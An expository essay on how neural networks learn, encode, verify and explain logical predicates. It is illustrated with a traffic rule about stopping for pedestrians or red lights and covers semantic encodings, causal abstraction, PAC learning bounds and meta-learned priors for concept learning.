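# Logical predicates in neural networks: teaching, proving and describing them, and the case for hybrid systems

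## Predicates, neural networks and the three demands

A logical predicate is a condition that is either true or false of a given thing. "Is an even number" is a predicate of numbers, and "there is a pedestrian on the road" is a predicate of traffic scenes. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the program gives the wanted outputs on a collection of examples. A network that sorts things into two classes in effect applies a predicate. For example, the network behind a car's camera may give a high output for scenes with a pedestrian and a low output for the rest, although no programmer wrote down what a pedestrian is. The network may have learned a different condition from the one its builders intended. Proving that it learned the right one and putting the learned condition into words are further problems.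 Some researchers respond to these difficulties with hybrid systems, which use a network to recognise what is in the input and explicit rules to draw conclusions from it.

A single traffic rule, that a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, raises most of the problems. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to show how a system can act correctly while its internal symbols mean the wrong things.

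### Predicates and formulas

The extension of a predicate is the set of things of which it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model-Theoretic Conceptions of Logical Consequence* illustrates this with a family of six, in which the extension of "Male" is the set {Matt, Evan}. "Married" applies to two people at a time, so its extension is a set of ordered pairs. The article identifies the meaning of a predicate with its extension. On that view, two conditions that are worded differently but true of the same things are the same predicate.

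In the traffic example, the predicates apply to scenes. Let P be true of a scene when there is a pedestrian on the road, R when a red light faces the car, and S when the car stops. The extension of P contains every scene with a pedestrian on the road, including those no camera has recorded.

A formula combines predicates with the connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if-then" (→). The traffic rule becomes (P ∨ R) → S. The "or" here is inclusive: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) reads it as "either … or … or both", which is what a driver wants when someone is crossing in front of a red light. An if-then formula is false in one case only, when its first part is true and its second part false. A truth table sets out the value of the formula for each combination:

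| Pedestrian (P) | Red light (R) | P ∨ R | Rule, if the car stops | Rule, if the car drives on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false |
| true | false | true | true | false |
| false | true | true | true | false |
| false | false | false | true | true |

In the bottom row, where the road is clear and there is no red light, the formula is true whatever the car does, so a car that never moves satisfies the rule. To require that the car stop only when it has a reason, we need the stronger formula S ↔ (P ∨ R), which is true when both sides have the same value.

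First-order logic adds the quantifiers "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀). "There is a pedestrian on the road" becomes ∃x (Person(x) ∧ OnRoad(x)), which is true of a scene when at least one object in it is both a person and on the road. The requirement on the car starts with a universal quantifier because it must hold for all scenes. A single bad scene therefore refutes it, while a list of good scenes proves it only if the list is complete.

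### Neural networks and training

The earliest model of a neural network described neurons in terms of logic. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, the neurophysiologist McCulloch and the logician Pitts (1943) reasoned that because a nerve cell either fires or does not, its firing can stand for a proposition. A neuron in their model fires if enough of its excitatory inputs have just fired and none of its inhibitory inputs has. A neuron with two excitatory inputs, P and R, computes "P or R" if one active input is enough to make it fire, and "P and R" if it needs both. If R is inhibitory instead, and P alone is enough to make the neuron fire, it computes "P and not R".

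From these parts McCulloch and Pitts proved that every network without loops has a logical expression that describes its behaviour. They also proved the converse with one restriction, stated in their third theorem: a network exists for every expression that is false when all its components are false. A neuron can therefore fire for "pedestrian or red light", but a "go" neuron that fires exactly when there is neither is impossible in this model, because nothing would excite it.

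Modern networks keep the arrangement and replace the all-or-nothing neuron with arithmetic. As d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, describe it, each unit scales the values of its neighbours by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a transfer function. In symbols,

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, and b a constant that lets a unit be active even when all its inputs are zero (so the "go" unit becomes possible). A common choice for f is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any sum z into a number between 0 and 1. Units stand in layers, each feeding the next. For a photograph the first inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the largest networks now have trillions of weights.

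Nobody chooses those weights by hand. Training starts from a collection of examples, each with the output that the builders want, and from a loss L, a number that grows as the network's outputs depart from the wanted ones. Gradient descent then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

with η a small step size. An algorithm called backpropagation works out the derivatives for all layers, starting at the output and moving back.

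Suppose a single logistic unit has two inputs, p for pedestrian and r for red light, each 1 or 0. Its weights and constant start at zero, so its output is 0.5 for every scene. The first example has a pedestrian and no red light, and its label is 1, for "stop". With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, the derivative with respect to the weighted sum is the output minus the label, here −0.5. With η = 1, the pedestrian weight and the constant both rise to 0.5. The red-light weight stays at zero because its input was zero. The output for this scene is now 0.73, which is better. The output for an empty road also rises, to 0.62, which is worse, and an example of an empty road will push the constant back down. Training a large network takes a great many such corrections, and no one ever states a condition for the output "stop".

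McCulloch and Pitts treated logic and networks as one subject, though they warned that their formal equivalence was not a factual explanation of how nerves work. Research on the two soon split, and from the 1950s symbolic AI represented knowledge in logic and explicit rules. The medical program MYCIN, for example, used about 450 rules to diagnose blood infections. Such programs took a lot of work to build and failed on cases their designers had not foreseen. The rival school, connectionism, used networks without explicit symbols. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in 1988 that the networks of the day lacked a basic feature of thought: anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that large modern networks have mostly overcome this objection, but notes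 that a misspelling or a change of capitals can still alter what a language model does. Meanwhile, researchers have returned to explicit symbols by combining them with networks. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematics, and language models that work with the proof checker Lean. In these systems, a network proposes a proof, and a program that applies fixed logical rules accepts or rejects it.

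### Written rules and training examples

The formula (P ∨ R) → S covers every scene, including those its author never imagined, while a training set covers only the scenes in it. Suppose the training scenes show an empty road, a pedestrian alone, or a red light alone, labelled "go", "stop" and "stop". The intended condition for stopping, "pedestrian or red light", fits all of them. So does "pedestrian or red light, but not both", which would make the car go when there is both a pedestrian and a red light. A single unit would still stop the car in that case, because if each weight alone is large enough to outweigh the constant, the two together are too. A network with more layers can represent either condition. Nothing the builders wrote down determines what it does when both are present, which depends on its architecture and the course of training.

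Engineers in the car industry faced this problem in practice. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, assumes that developers begin with a complete specification of each safety requirement. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) asked what the specification for recognizing a pedestrian would be. They argue that a training set is not an adequate substitute because it is inherently incomplete, may not represent the roads the car will drive on, and tends to contain few dangerous cases, since those are rare.

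They also estimated the damage by calculating what share of the standard's checking methods remains usable, weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each. Without a specification, but with software that people can read, 50% of verification methods and 52% of testing methods remain usable. With a specification but software that nobody can read, the shares are 26% for verification and 97% for testing. Verification in ISO 26262 includes inspection and walkthroughs by human reviewers as well as formal proof, which is partly why its share falls so far when the software is unreadable. These figures do not measure how many faults each method finds, so they are a rough guide to the loss of safety.

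A complete written definition of "pedestrian" may not exist. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from the dictionary definition, a person going on foot, and suggests that "person" would come closer to what the designers mean, since the dictionary definition leaves out someone in a wheelchair. The white paper also gives examples a larger role than Salay and Czarnecki do, and would let a training set complement the explicit items of a specification. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Salay and Czarnecki object to using examples in place of a specification and accept that human categories need examples as well as rules. More recent official guidance, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems on which a carmaker can base a safety argument, but it does not cover deep neural networks in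 detail, and ISO already lists it for revision.

The traffic rule "stop if P or R" is easy to write down. The hard part is P itself, which people leave to a neural network.

### Precision, verifiability and readability

Someone who depends on such a network can ask three things of it. Precision means that the network has the intended extension, so it outputs "yes" for exactly the inputs of which the intended predicate is true. Verifiability means that someone can prove this for every input in a stated set. Readability means that a person can understand an accurate description of what the network computes. A high score on a test set is evidence of precision but does not prove it, because precision also covers inputs outside the test set.

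A network can be precise without meeting the other two demands. Marconato and colleagues consider a car in which a network assigns true or false to symbols named "pedestrian" and "red light", and a traffic rule then determines the action. Training rewards only the correct action. Since the rule treats the two symbols alike, the network can switch on "red light" whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and the extension of "stop" will still be exactly right. But when the car stops for a pedestrian at a green light, the explanation read from its symbols is a red light that is not there. An engineer would also have trouble proving that the car always stops for pedestrians, because the claim has to be stated with the symbol "pedestrian", which no longer tracks people on the road. The fault becomes dangerous when the rules change, for instance to let an emergency vehicle proceed as long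 as no pedestrian is present.

A proof can hold for a network whose extension is wrong. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a classifier of handwritten digits with a proof that, for 87% of the test images, changing each pixel's brightness by at most 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, could not move the network off the correct answer. They then altered images within that limit to try to make people see a different digit. The network's label matched the human labellers' on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and on 12% of those altered by hand, the latter being about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. The proof was valid, but its specification wrongly assumed that changes of this size always leave the digit the same.

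Marra and colleagues give an even simpler case. A network reads three images of digits, and the only requirement is that its labels for the first two add up to its label for the third. A network that labels every image 0 always meets this requirement, since 0 + 0 = 0, but it has learned nothing about digits. As with the car that never leaves its parking space, the formula is satisfied but means less than the people who wrote it thought.

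Readability is the easiest of the three demands to overrate, because a clear description can be false. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), a study of a self-driving car's motion planner, reports that the car kept stopping at one spot beside a traffic cone. The driver thought it was braking for the cone. A readout of the planner in terms of human concepts showed that "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each halt, though no vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place, with nearly the same speed profile and the same rise in that concept, so the readout was right and the driver was wrong. Even the correct explanation met only the demand for readability. It accurately described, in plain words, a predicate with the wrong extension, but one experiment at one location could not establish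 where else the planner would detect a vehicle that did not exist.

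## What it means for a network to encode a predicate

A neural network's activations are numbers, so the claim that a network has the concept of a pedestrian, or that it follows a traffic rule, relies on some scheme for reading truth values off those numbers. A different scheme can support a different claim about the same network. In *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2025) define what a complete scheme contains. They call a network that meets their definition a semantic encoding of a set of formulas.

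The definition uses two terms from logic, "interpretation" and "model". An atom is a statement without connectives, such as P, "there is a pedestrian on the road". An interpretation assigns true or false to every atom, and a model of a set of formulas is an interpretation that makes them all true. The formula S ↔ (P ∨ R) means that the car stops exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. It has four models, one for each combination of truth values for P and R.

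### States, truth values and how to combine them

A state of a network is the list of its neurons' values at one moment. Anyone who claims that a network encodes a predicate has to choose which states to consider, which interpretations each state represents, and how to combine the information from several states.

Only the states that the network settles into count. In a network without loops, each of these states is an input paired with the output it produces. A network with loops may settle into a single state or repeat a cycle forever, in which case every state in the cycle counts. The encoding map, i, assigns each of these states a set of interpretations rather than just one, because a state may fix some atoms and leave others open. For example, if the only visible neuron stands for P, its firing is compatible with both a red light and a green one.

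To combine these sets, Odense and d'Avila Garcez use either union or intersection. Union suits the case where each state describes a complete situation, so that together the states list the possibilities. Intersection suits the case where each state supplies one piece of information about the same situation. If X_inf is the set of states that count and Agg is the chosen operation, the network N represents the interpretations

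M_N = Agg({i(x) : x ∈ X_inf}).

N is a neural model of a set of formulas L if M_N is not empty and all its members are models of L. It is a semantic encoding of L if, in addition, the formulas true in every member of M_N are exactly those that follow from L. The usual way to prove this is to show that M_N contains exactly the models of L.

### A network worked by hand

The example that Odense and d'Avila Garcez begin with has four neurons. With its atoms renamed for the traffic rule, P and R are the inputs, h is a hidden neuron and S is the output. A neuron takes the value 1 if its weighted inputs plus its bias come to at least zero, and 0 otherwise. Nothing feeds into P, whose bias is 1, or into R, whose bias is −1. The hidden neuron receives P and R, and S receives h, all with weight 1, and both h and S have bias −1. The new values are therefore

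P′ = 1, R′ = 0, h′ = 1 if P + R − 1 ≥ 0, S′ = 1 if h − 1 ≥ 0.

The matching logic program has three rules: S ← P, S ← R, and P ←. The arrow means "if", and the last rule has no condition after it, so it states as a fact that there is a pedestrian.

Suppose the network starts with no pedestrian, a red light and a stopped car. All neurons update at once, using the old values. P switches on and R switches off because of their biases. The old R was 1, so h gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 and fires. The old h was 0, so S gets −1 and switches off. h is now 1, so S switches on again at the next update.

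| | P | R | h | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After update 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After update 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each pass of the logic program makes an atom true if a rule for it has its conditions met, and false otherwise. From the same start, the first pass makes P true because it is a fact, S true because R was true, and R false because no rule produces it. A second pass changes nothing, so the program's model is "pedestrian, no red light, stop", which is the network's stable state with h left out. The network also reaches this state within three updates from every other starting state. From all 16 starting states, two updates of the network have the same effect on P, R and S as one pass of the program.

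This network describes a single scene, because its biases fix P and R. For use in a car, an engineer would instead hold these two inputs at the values from the perception system. The network then has four stable states, and their union gives exactly the four models of S ↔ (P ∨ R), so the network is a semantic encoding of that formula. The weaker rule (P ∨ R) → S has a fifth model, in which the car stops on an empty road. No stable state represents that model, so the network is a neural model of the weaker rule but not a semantic encoding of it. Intersection would be the wrong operation here because no interpretation agrees with all four states, so the result would be empty.

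### Built in, shown in behaviour, or readable inside

The strongest guarantee comes from setting the weights by hand. KBANN, a system from 1994, gives each atom a neuron and sets the weights so that the neuron for a rule's conclusion fires when all the rule's conditions hold. If several rules share a conclusion, each rule gets its own hidden neuron. Without these hidden neurons, the neuron for S could not represent both S ← A ∧ B and S ← C ∧ D. If A and B together reach the threshold of S, and C and D do too, the four weights add up to at least twice the threshold. Then either A and C together or B and D together must also reach it, so S would fire in a case where neither rule applies.

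CILP, from 1999, has one hidden neuron for each rule and feeds the output layer back into the input layer, so the network repeats the program's passes until nothing changes. It also allows negated conditions, and its smooth activation functions let engineers train the network further with backpropagation. A proof guarantees that the initial network encodes the program, provided the program's passes eventually stop producing changes. The guarantee no longer holds once training begins, and d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that the rules may disappear as the weights change.

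A network can also encode a formula in its behaviour alone. Odense and d'Avila Garcez say that a network implements a logical classifier if it outputs 1 exactly when its input represents a situation in which a given formula is true. They prove that this is equivalent to being a semantic encoding of "output ↔ formula". Two networks with entirely different internal workings can therefore encode the same formula. The result requires a mapping from inputs to situations. For a camera image, that mapping has to specify whether the image shows a pedestrian.

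Claims about the inside of a network need something more, because the definition ignores hidden neurons: two states with the same visible values stand for the same interpretations. Researchers who read "approaching stopped vehicle" off the middle of a driving network are in effect declaring some hidden activations visible. They may do so with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, but an activation can track a condition without affecting what the network does. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, therefore require the correspondence to survive intervention. If N is the network, H the proposed algorithm, c a change to the network's internal state and ω(c) the corresponding change to the algorithm, then

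τ(Run(N_c)) = Run(H_ω(c)),

where τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. In practice, a researcher might record the activations that supposedly stand for P in a scene with a pedestrian and insert them while the network processes an empty road. The output should change to "stop". If the second scene already has a red light, it should stay the same.

### One neuron or many

In the network from the worked example, each symbol has its own neuron, an arrangement researchers call localist. This makes the encoding map easy to state, but it requires too many neurons when a predicate applies to many things. For example, "Pedestrian(x)" yields a separate atom for every image x, and each atom needs its own neuron.

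The alternative is a distributed representation, in which a pattern over several neurons identifies the atom. For four scenes, labelled 11, 10, 01 and 00, and two predicates, MustStop and Stops, a localist network needs eight neurons, one for each predicate in each scene. Another example from Odense and d'Avila Garcez, renamed in the same way, needs four. Two hold the scene's label, and two hold the truth values of the predicates for that scene. Both predicate neurons fire if at least one label neuron does. Each stable state now fixes the predicates for one scene and leaves the other three open, so the right operation is intersection. This leaves one interpretation, in which both predicates are true of 11, 10 and 01 and false of 00. With 20 label neurons, the same design would cover more than a million scenes using 22 neurons in all.

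In a camera network, the pixels replace the label. Intersecting over all possible images then gives the extension of the network's predicate, which is the set of images for which it outputs "pedestrian". D'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that ordinary training also fits this scheme. Each labelled image amounts to a sentence such as Pedestrian(image 1), and a network that classifies every training image correctly is a neural model of its training set.

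A truth value can also be spread across several neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that must detect whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal. One neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Either can be zero when the inputs differ, so neither shows on its own whether they are equal, but the two neurons have the same value exactly when x₁ = x₂. In large trained networks, a single neuron often helps represent several concepts. Many researchers therefore assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations and can be read with a weighted sum, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis.

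### How much freedom the mapping can have

With no limits on the encoding map, the claim that a network encodes a rule becomes empty. Someone could declare that the stable state of the worked network, (1, 0, 1, 1), stands for "no pedestrian, a red light, and the car drives on". The same weights would then encode a rule for running red lights. Odense and d'Avila Garcez note that any network with a single stable state encodes any consistent set of formulas in this way. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle made the same objection to the idea that the brain is a computer. Searle argued that under a free enough mapping, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

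Even sensible mappings can imply that the same device computes different functions. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir describe an electrical device with two inputs. It outputs a high voltage (7–10 volts) if exactly one input is high, a low voltage (0–3) if both are low, and a middle voltage (4–6) otherwise. If middle and high both count as true, the device computes "or". If only high counts as true, it computes "one or the other, but not both". If only low counts as true, it computes "and". Suppose the inputs were a pedestrian detector and a red-light detector. With both high, the output would be around 5 volts, and whether that means "stop" would depend on what the brakes do at 5 volts. Several of the philosophers the paper surveys would decide in roughly this way, by looking at what the system is for or how it interacts with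 its surroundings. This approach works well for an output wired to a brake, but less well for a neuron deep inside a network, because its effects pass through thousands of other neurons.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that the intervention test does not rule out arbitrary mappings. If the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task, even under interventions. The proof assumes, among other things, that no layer loses information about the input. It shows only that a mapping exists, and such a mapping might be impossible to learn from limited data or might fail on new inputs.

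Sutter and colleagues tested language models on completing sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The algorithm they compared the models with had to track the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear mapping, models with random weights, which had learned nothing, matched the algorithm's answers under intervention 100% of the time on held-out examples. With linear mappings, the match came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it rose during training roughly as the model's performance did. A restricted mapping can thus distinguish a network that has learned the task from one that has not, but it will miss concepts that a network stores non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks do this. They found no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be, so a sensible precaution is to fix the type of mapping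 in advance and also try it on an untrained network.

Requiring one neuron per atom is even stricter, but it does not fix what the symbols refer to, because once the inputs of the example network are free, swapping the names P and R leaves the encoding intact. D'Avila Garcez and Odense would also judge an encoding by whether it helps the network learn its data, but they concede that nobody has found general conditions for this.

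### Trained networks with real-valued activations

A trained network's activations usually vary continuously, so someone has to choose the cut-off above which a predicate counts as true. The single unit trained earlier gave 0.73 for a scene with a pedestrian, which means "stop" with a cut-off of 0.5 and "go" with a cut-off of 0.9. CILP, whose activations run from −1 to 1, instead counts values near zero as unknown.

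Another option is to keep the number and treat it as a degree of truth, as in fuzzy logic, or as a probability. These two readings can lead to different actions. Suppose a network gives 0.4 for a pedestrian and 0.3 for a red light. A common fuzzy version of "or" takes the larger value, 0.4. If the numbers are probabilities of independent events, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58. A car that stops at anything above 0.5 would drive on under the fuzzy reading and stop under the probabilistic one.

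Since trained networks seldom satisfy a formula perfectly, Odense and d'Avila Garcez add a fidelity measure, a score from 0 to 1 that reaches 1 only for a neural model. They leave open the choice of measure, which affects the score. If the car in this example drives on, the rule (P ∨ R) → S is true to degree 0.6 on the fuzzy reading and has a probability of 0.42 on the probabilistic reading. A fidelity score therefore means little without the name of the measure used.

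Even with all these choices made, there are too many states to find the extension of "pedestrian" by running the network on each one. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take more than 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms, and a car's camera produces far larger images. Anyone who wants to know whether the extension is correct must therefore either test a sample or prove something about every image at once.

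## Teaching a network a predicate from few examples

A few labelled examples leave most of a predicate's values undetermined. Suppose a traffic scene has only four yes-or-no features: pedestrian, red light, rain and darkness. These features give 2⁴ = 16 kinds of scene. A predicate assigns true or false to each kind, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 predicates are possible. Labelling one scene of each of nine kinds fixes nine of the 16 values. Each of the other seven can still be true or false, so 2⁷ = 128 predicates fit the labels.

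Of these 128 predicates, 64 are true of any given unlabelled scene and 64 are false. A learner that treated them as equally likely would therefore put the probability that the predicate is true of an unlabelled scene at 50%, however many labelled scenes it had seen. To do better than chance on unlabelled scenes, it has to assume in advance that some predicates are more likely than others.

### How many examples are enough

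The simplest such assumption is that the intended predicate belongs to a limited set H, such as the predicates that a certain kind of formula can express. The learner picks any member of H that fits all m examples. We can then work out how large m must be so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen predicate is wrong on at most a fraction ε of future inputs.

Consider a predicate that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs. One random example agrees with it with probability less than 1 − ε, and m independent examples all agree with it with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| such predicates, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

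m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Suppose there are 20 features, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, and H consists of the conjunctions, which are formulas that join conditions with "and". A conjunction can require each feature to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so H contains 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, conjunctions. The natural logarithm of 3²⁰ is about 22, so the bound is (22 + 3)/0.1 = 250 examples. The bound applies to the traffic rule because "the car may drive on" is the conjunction "no pedestrian and no red light", which ignores the other 18 features.

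If H contains every predicate of the 20 features, the bound gives about 7.3 million examples. There are only 1,048,576 different objects, so showing the learner each one once would take fewer examples.

Leslie Valiant introduced guarantees of this kind in 1984 as "probably approximately correct" learning. They assume that future inputs come from the same source as the examples, and they limit only the overall share of errors. If a pedestrian and a red light occur together in 1% of scenes, a car that drives on in every one of those scenes is still within the allowed error rate of ε = 0.1. Lowering ε to 0.001 raises the number of examples needed to about 25,000. The calculation also assumes the 20 features are given, whereas a camera supplies pixels.

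### A preference for short formulas

Restricting H is one form of inductive bias, which is anything that leads a learner to favour some solutions over others. In an example from Griffiths and colleagues, a learner is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. One learner might offer "3,4 -> 5", thinking of the number line, and another "3,4 -> 3", reusing the 3. A single example is not enough to determine which of them is right.

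A softer bias leaves every predicate possible but gives each one a prior probability. Rational Rules, a model of human concept learning that Noah Goodman and colleagues published in 2008, does this with a grammar that generates formulas. Each formula joins alternatives with "or", and each alternative joins feature conditions with "and". The grammar builds a formula by randomly choosing which features to mention, which values to require, and whether to add another condition or another alternative. Longer formulas need more of these choices, so each one is less likely.

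With four features and equal chances at every choice, the formula "feature 1 is 0" has probability 1/32, while a formula with two alternatives of two conditions each has probability 1/262,144. Rational Rules does not fix these chances, but length has a similar effect there. The sample bound also holds for such a prior, with ln(1/prior) replacing ln|H|, so short formulas need fewer examples than long ones.

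The model also allows for wrong labels. Each example that a formula gets wrong divides the formula's weight by eᵇ, where b is set higher when the labels are more trusted. Suppose "feature 1 is 0" gets two of nine examples wrong, and a four-condition formula gets all nine right. With b = 1, the two errors divide the short formula's weight by about 7, and it remains over 1,000 times as probable as the long one. With b = 7, they divide its weight by 1.2 million, and the long formula becomes about 150 times as probable as the short one. The model classifies a new object by a weighted vote of all the formulas.

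### Putting the preference into a network

In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) used meta-learning to transfer this prior to a network that contains no formulas. In meta-learning, a network practises on many small learning problems so that it will learn the next one quickly.

They drew 10,000 concepts from the Rational Rules grammar. For each, they made a training set of up to 20 examples, chosen at random from the 16 possible objects with repeats allowed, and a test set of all 16 objects. They flipped some labels at random, as the Rational Rules model assumes. The network had five layers and took the feature values as input.

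Their meta-learning method, MAML, searches for good starting weights, θ. For each concept, it adjusts the weights by gradient descent on the training set, which gives new weights θ − α∇L_train(θ), where α is the step size. It then measures the loss of these new weights on the test set. The starting weights change so as to reduce the total of these losses,

Σ L_test(θ − α∇L_train(θ)),

over all the concepts. The procedure therefore rewards starting weights that do well after a little training on a new concept. Since short formulas come up most often in the sample, it mostly rewards quick learning of those.

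Marinescu and colleagues then gave the network a classic task that Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer devised in 1978. The learner sees nine of the 16 objects, five labelled A and four labelled B, and then classifies all 16. The human answers come from a 1994 experiment. Seven of the objects show the pattern. Each entry is the probability of answering A:

| Object | Label in training | People | Rational Rules | Prior-trained network | Standard network |
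|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0100 | A | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 1000 | A | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 0011 | B | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 1111 | B | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 0000 | none | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 1100 | none | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 1011 | none | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

The standard network had the same architecture but random starting weights. It gave 0.52 for every object, so it explained none of the variation in the human answers (R² = 0). The prior-trained network reached R² = 0.95, close to the 0.98 of Rational Rules.

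Before the network received the nine examples, it had already processed up to 360,000 labelled examples, with up to 20 training examples and 16 test examples for each of 10,000 concepts.

### How much the brief training explains

The standard network's 0.52 applies even to the nine objects whose labels it had seen, so it had not learned its training set. Marinescu and colleagues list one epoch, a single pass through the examples, among the settings for this architecture, and report no standard network trained for longer. The comparison shows that random weights are a poor starting point for very short training, but not how a standard network would classify new objects once it had learned the nine examples.

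The task is easy for much simpler networks. The rule "at least two of features 1, 3 and 4 are 0" fits all nine examples, and a single unit can represent it with equal weights on those three features. The rule also matches the human majority on all seven unlabeled objects.

A single logistic unit with all its weights at zero gets close to the human pattern after one gradient step of size 0.1 on the nine examples together. The four weights become −0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.05, and the constant becomes 0.05. The outputs stay close to one half, between 0.45 and 0.51, but their squared correlation with the human answers over the 16 objects is 0.96. Unlike this unit, the prior-trained network also gets the size of the probabilities right. Still, a high correlation on this task is weak evidence of a preference for short formulas, because a unit that only adds up features achieves it too.

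Better evidence comes from concepts that no weighted sum of features can separate. In a 1981 experiment, people learned one such concept and one that a weighted sum can separate. The first has 0011 and 1100 in category A, and 1010 and 0101 in category B. The two items in each category together contain every feature exactly once, so any weighted sum has the same total for both categories and cannot put both A's above a cut-off and both B's below it. People nevertheless learned this concept more easily than the separable one, as did the prior-trained network.

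Another comparison uses six concepts defined on three features, from a 1961 study by Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins. People learn "features 1 and 2 have the same value" faster than "at least two of the three features are 0", although a single unit can represent only the second concept. The prior-trained network broadly reproduced the human order of difficulty across the six. These results support the claim that meta-learning gave the network something like a preference for short formulas. However, a standard network trained until it fitted its examples would have been a fairer comparison here too.

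In the same study, the network clearly failed on a task from 1982 in which the formula "features 3 and 4 have the same value" fits all eight labelled objects. The formula needs four conditions when written in the grammar's form, so it was rare among the 10,000 practice concepts. With b = 7, the network learned the labelled objects almost perfectly, giving at least 0.96 for every A and at most 0.03 for every B. On the eight unlabelled objects, people at the end of their training mostly followed the formula, but the network leaned the opposite way on all eight. For object 0000, for example, it gave 0.14 where people gave 0.66. A test on only the labelled objects would have wrongly suggested that the network had learned the rule.

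Comparing random with meta-learned weights in one architecture also doesn't show what the architecture contributes. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) raises the question of whether suitable starting weights could give different architectures the same bias.

### Examples in a prompt

A large language model can learn a new predicate without any change to its weights, through in-context learning. The user puts labelled examples into the prompt, followed by a new case, and the model continues the text with a label. Griffiths and colleagues treat this as a second form of meta-learning, in which the fixed weights hold the structure shared by many tasks and the examples in the prompt select a behaviour. In Bayesian terms, the weights represent a distribution over tasks, and the prompt narrows it.

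*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) tested several language models on an existing experiment in which people work out logical rules from examples. The language models matched human behaviour at least as well as Bayesian models that build rules from logical parts, which were previously the best account of the experiment.

As with MAML, much of the training happens before the model sees the few examples of the new predicate. Griffiths and colleagues note that language models train on trillions of words, while a person learns language from an estimated 10 to 100 million. This may not matter to an engineer who has only nine labelled scenes, since someone else has already done the pretraining. But a pretrained model gets its bias from its training text, and nobody wrote that bias down explicitly, as Goodman and colleagues did with their grammar, so it is harder to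 predict which predicates it will be wrong for.

### Which formulas gradient descent finds

With plenty of examples, ordinary networks do well on many logical formulas. In *Understanding Boolean Function Learnability on Deep Neural Networks*, Tavares, Avelar and colleagues (2020) trained networks with two hidden layers of 200 and 100 neurons to recognise whether an assignment of truth values makes a given formula true. Some formulas expressed graph problems, such as colouring the points of a graph with three colours so that no two connected points share a colour. Average accuracy on held-out examples was at least 99.7% for every type of graph problem, and the lowest accuracy on any single formula was 98.2%. On 13 much larger formulas, one of them with 486,193 variables, the networks made no errors.

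These results are less impressive than they look, because the examples again fit both the intended predicate and a much simpler one. Tavares and colleagues drew the false cases at random and used a solver to find the true ones. In the smallest colouring problems, the formula has 90 variables, three for each of 30 points. A correct colouring makes exactly one of each three true, so every true case has 30 true variables. A random assignment has about 45, and has 30 or fewer only about once in a thousand. A single unit that counts true variables could therefore classify about 99.9% of the examples correctly without checking whether any connected points share a colour, and the networks averaged 99.92% on these problems.

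Small formulas were harder to learn. Tavares and colleagues also generated 110,000 random formulas with 10 to 100 variables, and their networks learned none of the 10-variable formulas perfectly. They suspect the cause was a shortage of positive examples. This is plausible because a typical 10-variable formula in their set has about 55 clauses, each of which rules out one-eighth of the assignments. On average, fewer than one of the 1,024 assignments satisfies every clause, so even a formula that can be true provides very few positive examples.

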